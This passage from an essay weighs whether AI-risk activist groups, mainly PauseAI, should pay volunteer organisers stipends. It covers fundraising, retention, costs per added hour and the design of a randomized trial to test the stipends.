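The histories are more useful on who decides about the money, which the experiments hardly address. In Mississippi the staff agreed on their own pay scale, and the first proposal included people who had been unpaid. In the UFW one man treated a request from 18 lawyers as a test of loyalty, and the union lost most of its legal department.

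## What the experience of AI risk groups shows so far

PauseAI launched its stipends in 2024, and most of what it has published about them is plans and appeals for money. SNCC and the farm workers' union, by contrast, left decades of papers and memories.

### How much PauseAI raised

PauseAI hoped that stipends would remove financial barriers, avoid reimbursement paperwork and make organisers feel they had an agreement to keep. The money came in quickly. Manifund, the platform that hosted the 2024 appeal, lists 16 donations worth $93,574, about twice the €42,000 that PauseAI wanted for 20 stipends.

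A single gift of $85,500 made up most of this. The donor, Greg Colbourn, wrote under PauseAI's appeal that the gift should count as general funding, which would complete the stipend fundraiser and help pay for new staff. The other 15 donations came to $8,074, enough for three stipends and part of a fourth. The total therefore mostly reflects one supporter's faith in PauseAI and is weak evidence of whether donors in general want to pay volunteers.

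On paper, PauseAI then had the money for all 20 stipends. It does not appear to have published how many it paid, how many events the recipients held or how many of them were still active after six months. PauseAI's undated list of achievements includes more than €40,000 in microgrants but gives no figure for stipends. PauseAI also promised an annual report by the end of June 2026, covering February 2024 to December 2025. That period should include most of the first round of stipends, but the report does not seem to be public.

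The results of the second appeal are also unclear, because the donation page may not have counted matching gifts. By mid-January 2026 the page showed about half of the €21,000 goal, but PauseAI had told donors that other supporters would match their gifts until the appeal reached its target. If the total excluded those matches, PauseAI may have had enough for all ten stipends rather than five.

Poor records probably explain some of the silence. In mid-2026, da Rui and Fournes wrote in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that PauseAI had no way of tracking participation in its campaigns until it began using a new tool for emailing politicians. Without such figures, a group would struggle to say what 20 organisers in different countries had achieved, even if they had all worked hard. The British branch has since built a platform where volunteers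 claim tasks and log their progress, and PauseAI is considering it for the other branches. The platform would make it equally easy to check on paid and unpaid volunteers.

### An agreement without the money

In a 2024 appeal to donors, PauseAI warned of unclear expectations, too much control from the centre, and the risk that some organisers might misrepresent AI risks or put people off the cause. Lucie Philippon, commenting on the appeal, praised PauseAI but already found some of the French branch's messages sensational and somewhat misleading.

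If a volunteer who receives a stipend spreads bad information, the group can stop paying her, but it will also find it harder to disown her because it was paying her at the time.

PauseAI has since found other ways to keep its message consistent. Da Rui and Fournes, who both hold senior posts in the movement, describe a federation in which every branch adopts the same core documents and every member signs a code of conduct. The central organisation can withdraw a branch's right to use the PauseAI name. Local groups pass important press requests to the communications director, but branches still decide almost everything else. PauseAI also requires people to sign a volunteer agreement before applying for a microgrant.

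When PauseAI launched its stipend, it listed the power to set guidelines as one of the advantages. It now has much of that power over people it doesn't pay, so this reason for stipends has become weaker. The worry about control remains, because a code of conduct can annoy unpaid volunteers too, but they won't see it as an attempt to buy their obedience.

Selecting the right people is still difficult. In a comment on da Rui and Fournes' essay, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. This is one person's guess about one country, but if it is roughly right, a group that gave stipends to newcomers could easily end up paying people to campaign on other issues.

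### Many applicants and few organisers

PauseAI doesn't seem to need stipends to attract interest. Da Rui and Fournes report that around 200 people apply to volunteer every month and that newcomers arrive faster than the organisation can take them in, although some branches have room. At that rate it would get 2,400 applications a year, while the most stipends it hoped to pay was 20. Their essay was an appeal for funds, so they had good reason to stress demand, and they don't say how many applicants go on to do any work.

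Losing organisers looks like the bigger problem. In the early years, some local or national groups ended because one or two of their main volunteers got busy or moved away. A stipend might make it easier for a busy volunteer to turn down a shift at work, but it will rarely stop someone from moving to another city.

Having a second organiser may protect a branch better than paying the first one. In a hypothetical branch, the only organiser has a 50% chance of staying for six months, and the branch closes if she leaves. A stipend that raises her chance of staying to 70% also raises the branch's chance of surviving to 70%. If she instead trains an unpaid colleague who also has a 50% chance of staying, the branch closes only if both leave. If they decide independently, the chance of that is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, so the branch has a 75% chance of surviving. Friends often quit together, which would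 lower that figure. But this approach needs no stipend, and the group could do both.

PauseAI's German branch already works somewhat like this. A full-time volunteer plans a new group's first event with local people, travels to their city, and helps with flyers and online publicity. The new group then joins a monthly call with the others, and the national branch tries to make sure the group can survive losing its leader. The branch also supplies meeting topics if the group wants them.

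A volunteer who commented on another copy of the essay, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, was left confused and demoralised by an early attempt at advocacy. The volunteer says their small branch has made the work easier by sharing sample emails to politicians and comparing the replies. An experienced volunteer can also join someone's first meeting with a politician or discuss it with them afterwards. The commenter still feels unsuited to advocacy and finds its results harder to measure than those of a day job in IT automation. A stipend of €175 a month seems unlikely to fix any of these difficulties.

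Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, is an extreme example of unpaid commitment. He worked full-time for PauseAI for two years without pay, mostly building the French branch. He had about ten years of experience in deep learning and had worked in quantitative finance, a background that makes two years without pay more feasible. Someone with the same conviction but no savings could not have done this, even with a stipend of €175 a month. Movements that rely on unpaid full-time work will tend to find their leaders among people who can afford to work without pay.

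### Stipends or staff

PauseAI US rejected volunteer stipends early on. In a 2024 reply to a donor, its executive director, Holly Elmore, wrote that Joep Meindertsma wanted to pay volunteers stipends, whereas PauseAI US planned to hire employees to coordinate volunteers for protests and lobbying. Elmore thought putting volunteers in leadership positions was poor planning, and admitted to being biased in favour of hiring employees. At the time, PauseAI US had three full-time employees and the global PauseAI organisation had none.

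The €42,000 that PauseAI wanted for 20 stipends would pay for about one junior employee, since a 40-hour week at the Dutch minimum wage costs roughly €30,600 a year before employer contributions. That employee would work about 2,080 hours a year, ignoring holidays. The stipends would match this if each led its recipient to volunteer two more hours a week. At three more hours a week, they would add 3,120 hours a year and look like better value than the employee.

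But Elmore wanted employees to mobilize other people. If a coordinator turned an extra 2% of PauseAI's 2,400 yearly applicants into volunteers by answering emails promptly, and those 48 people each gave two hours a week for six months, they would add about 2,500 hours to the coordinator's own 2,080. These figures are invented, and a bad coordinator might add nothing. Still, staff seem to be worth more to a group with a queue of willing people than to one that has trouble finding any.

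PauseAI has moved towards Elmore's position. It spent its Future of Life Institute grant on paid positions, and by mid-2026 a small professional executive team had replaced a leadership team of around 20 people. According to da Rui and Fournes' essay, $300,000 a year would keep the executive team running, $1 million would add regional organisers and several directors, and $3.5 million would pay for much more of everything. The plans include seed funding for new branches but no stipends. On its microgrants page, PauseAI says it may discuss a contractor arrangement with people who propose ongoing work.

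Hardly any of this money was certain. PauseAI had run on less than $600,000 in total since 2023, and in mid-2026 it expected its funds to run out in October. A volunteer who began a six-month stipend that June would have been promised money until November, after the group expected to run out.

The branches' funding was no more secure. PauseAI's central organisation had paid all of the British branch's costs, but under the new federation each national branch has to raise its own money. In an update on the British branch's appeal, Joseph Miller reported about £5,000 from individual donors, which covers roughly 18 days of its costs. Gates thinks shortages like this make groups too cautious to act even when they could. A group that isn't sure it can pay its staff next month is also in a poor position to start paying volunteers.

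### Students, event helpers and a choice of amounts

Students who run AI safety groups have a good claim to a stipend, because many of them have little money and would otherwise be working a paid job. They also leave when they graduate, whether or not they receive a stipend. A student in her final year could run an excellent group, hand it over to two successors and still count as having quit six months later. For a university group, it makes more sense to ask whether the group is still active the following autumn than whether the same person is.

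People in the effective altruism movement, where PauseAI's German branch looks for some of its local leaders, also debate whether to pay volunteers. Helpers at an event typically give a few days rather than several months. The argument for paying them is that some travel for hours or turn down paid work to be there, and that wanting to help doesn't remove money worries. The argument against is that an organiser may spend a lot on people who would have come for free, and that payment may make a favour feel like a job.

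One suggestion is to let each volunteer choose an amount according to need, for example nothing, $100, $200 or $500. People who could manage without the money would have to ask themselves whether they really needed the extra $100. This system resembles the need-based pay scale that the Mississippi civil rights workers agreed on, except that nobody would check whether volunteers needed the amount they chose.

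The people who most need the money may be the most reluctant to ask for it, while less scrupulous volunteers can take the top amount. Volunteers may also worry about how their choice makes them look, so the group should keep the choices private. In the Netherlands, $500 every month would exceed the tax-free limit, but a smaller range would fit under it. Letting volunteers choose their own amount is still well worth trying at an event, where a mistake would waste only one weekend of the organisers' time.

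### The charge that protests are staged

After a newspaper named Extinction Rebellion's paid activists in 2019, the movement had to publicly defend covering their living expenses. AI protesters have begun to face a related accusation. In *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, an article for the conservative website Legal Insurrection, Eastman (2026) puts "protests" in quotation marks when introducing demonstrations in San Francisco, in Poland and at OpenAI's office in Bellevue, near Seattle.

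*Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue* (Bishop, 2026) describes demonstrators who wore hot pink vests marking them as "AI agents" and entered the lobby with balloons, singing "Happy Rogue Day to OpenAI". The protest was one stop in a national campaign.

Calling a protest manufactured is different from saying that someone paid the protesters, and people can attend a professionally planned event out of real fear. Matching vests prove that somebody organised the event, which organisers don't hide. KQED reports that Irreplaceable, a nonprofit founded by climate activists, civil rights leaders and national unions, arranged the October 2026 walkout in 50 American cities and college campuses.

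A stipend would nonetheless give critics firmer evidence. Under PauseAI's original terms, an organiser could meet her side of the agreement by holding a protest, among other events, so a journalist could accurately write that the group pays people who organise protests. How much this matters depends on the size of the crowd. Ten stipend recipients would make up about 3% of a march of 300, the size of the one PauseAI helped to organise in London in February 2026. They would make up more than 40% of a rally of two dozen, the turnout outside OpenAI's San Francisco office in October. The city can draw larger crowds, though. *Photos* (Hunter, 2026) covers hundreds of people marching there that July between the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

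The accusation could also weaken a campaign's effect on politicians. Da Rui and Fournes rely on the sociologist Charles Tilly's idea that political leaders respond to a movement's worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Payment mainly makes volunteers seem less committed, since a member of parliament can doubt their motives just as a volunteer's friends can in Bénabou and Tirole's model. A politician who learns that a visiting organiser receives €175 a month may take the organiser a little less seriously, but has less reason to discount a few hundred emails from unpaid constituents.

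More than a hundred members of PauseAI France pay to belong, which sends the opposite signal. A branch with both paying members and a few stipended organisers can reasonably say that its supporters chose to fund the work.

A group that pays stipends should publish the amount, the number of recipients and what they do before someone else does. PauseAI already publishes the amount. Da Rui and Fournes expect hostility and write that parts of the AI industry are trying to portray local opponents of data centres as saboteurs or foreign plants.

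### What an extra hour costs

Michaël Trazzi, a donor to PauseAI's 2024 appeal, thought €2,100 was quite cheap for the work a volunteer could do in a year. That is €5.05 an hour over 416 hours. But each extra hour costs that little only if the volunteer would have done no work without the money.

As an illustration, suppose that an organiser already gives five hours a week and a stipend raises this to eight. She works 3 × 52 = 156 more hours in a year, so each added hour costs €2,100 ÷ 156 = €13.46. If h₀ is her weekly hours without the stipend and h₁ her weekly hours with it, the cost of each added hour is

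2,100 / (52 × (h₁ − h₀))

| Weekly hours without a stipend | Weekly hours with it | Hours added in a year | Cost per added hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 416 | €5.05 |
| 2 | 8 | 312 | €6.73 |
| 5 | 8 | 156 | €13.46 |
| 6 | 8 | 104 | €20.19 |
| 7 | 8 | 52 | €40.38 |

PauseAI Australia's seven regulars average about 5.7 hours a week. Using a stipend to raise one of them to eight hours would cost €17.67 per added hour, above the Dutch minimum wage of €14.71. The stipend would cost less per added hour than that wage only if it added at least two and three-quarter hours a week.

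PauseAI's preference for proven volunteers therefore directs the money to the people who can add the fewest extra hours. This can still make sense if an extra hour from an experienced organiser is worth several from a beginner.

Two adjustments make the stipend look better. First, it replaces expenses. If the group would otherwise have reimbursed €25 a month, the extra cost is €1,800 a year, and going from five hours a week to eight costs €11.54 per added hour. Second, the stipend may keep someone who would have left. An organiser who gives eight hours a week might quit after three months unpaid but stay for six with a stipend. The group would then gain 13 weeks of work, or 104 hours, for €1,050, about €10.10 an hour. Her weekly hours would not change, so a group that looked only at those would think it had wasted the money.

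### How to run a fair test

These calculations all depend on what volunteers would have done without the money, which PauseAI can't learn by observing only the people it pays. It could find out by assigning stipends to suitable applicants by lottery and comparing those who received one with those who didn't, if the lottery were large enough.

Suppose that half of unpaid organisers are still active after six months, and that a stipend raises this to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise this large at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly

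n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3] / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 90

people in each group. Here 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. The terms in square brackets measure how much luck affects who stays in each group. Ninety six-month stipends at €1,050 cost €94,500, or roughly €95,000. The bottom of the fraction is the square of the effect, so smaller effects quickly become unaffordable. A rise from 50% to 60%, for example, would need about 384 people in each group.

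A trial with ten or twenty stipends is too small to settle whether they sustain or erode volunteer effort. If five of ten unpaid organisers stayed, all ten paid organisers would have to stay for the difference to be statistically significant by the standard test. With twenty people in each group, the trial would detect a real rise in retention from 50% to 70% about one time in four at best.

Unpaid participants cost much less than paid ones, so a group can save money by including more of them in the trial. With three unpaid organisers for every paid one, the trial needs about 58 stipends, costing €60,900, and 174 unpaid organisers. It would still need more than 40 stipends however many unpaid people took part. PauseAI's 2024 appeal raised between €85,000 and €90,000 at the exchange rates of the time, which would have covered the version with 58 stipends if donors had intended all of the money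 for it.

Finding 232 suitable organisers would be harder. PauseAI could spread the trial over several rounds, with 20 stipends and 60 unpaid places every six months, and reach the target in a year and a half. It could also run the trial jointly with other groups. Either way, the researchers should compare paid and unpaid people within the same round and country, because a frightening news story could make everyone more active in one round than in the next.

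The group should decide who qualifies before the draw, perhaps by requiring three months of steady work and a realistic commitment to eight hours a week. Someone outside the organising team should then draw the names. The draft terms give priority to volunteers with "high impact potential", and a director who believes in a particular organiser will be tempted to give her a stipend. The director can still do so, but must then exclude that organiser from the trial.

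Everyone in the draw should sign the same agreement and have the same monthly call, whether or not they win. Otherwise the trial would have the same problem as Experience Corps, whose stipended volunteers had also made a firmer commitment. Those who lose should still be able to claim expenses such as flyers, so that any difference between the two groups comes mainly from being paid regularly for their time.

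The group also needs to define "active" in advance, for instance as having finished at least one logged task in the sixth month. Whoever counts the active volunteers shouldn't know who receives the money. People who drop out should still be counted in the group the lottery assigned them to, because removing recipients who quit in the second month would make the stipend seem to retain more people than it did.

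Some people who lose the stipend lottery may quit out of disappointment, which would make the stipend look more effective than it is. The group could check for this by randomly choosing a few branches to have no lottery and seeing whether their unpaid organisers stay longer than the losers do. It shouldn't promise the losers a stipend in the next round, because they might stay only to collect it.

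A lottery is harder to defend when some applicants can't volunteer without the money. The group could fund them outright and leave them out of the trial, but then the trial wouldn't measure how stipends affect the people they might help most. As a compromise, it could give applicants in financial need a better chance of winning and correct for this in the analysis. The comparison remains fair as long as the chances are known and nobody is certain to win or lose.

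Measuring hours instead of retention could make the trial cheaper. If a stipend adds three hours a week and organisers' weekly hours typically vary by about four, the trial would need 28 people in each group and cost €29,400. The four-hour figure is a guess that a pilot would have to check. Paid volunteers also have a reason to report eight hours even if they worked fewer, so the researchers should rely on logged tasks and events as far as they can.

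The group should keep measuring outcomes for at least six months after the last payment, since the theories disagree most about what happens then. A group with only ten stipends can at least publish how many recipients finished the term, what they did each month and how many were still volunteering six months later.
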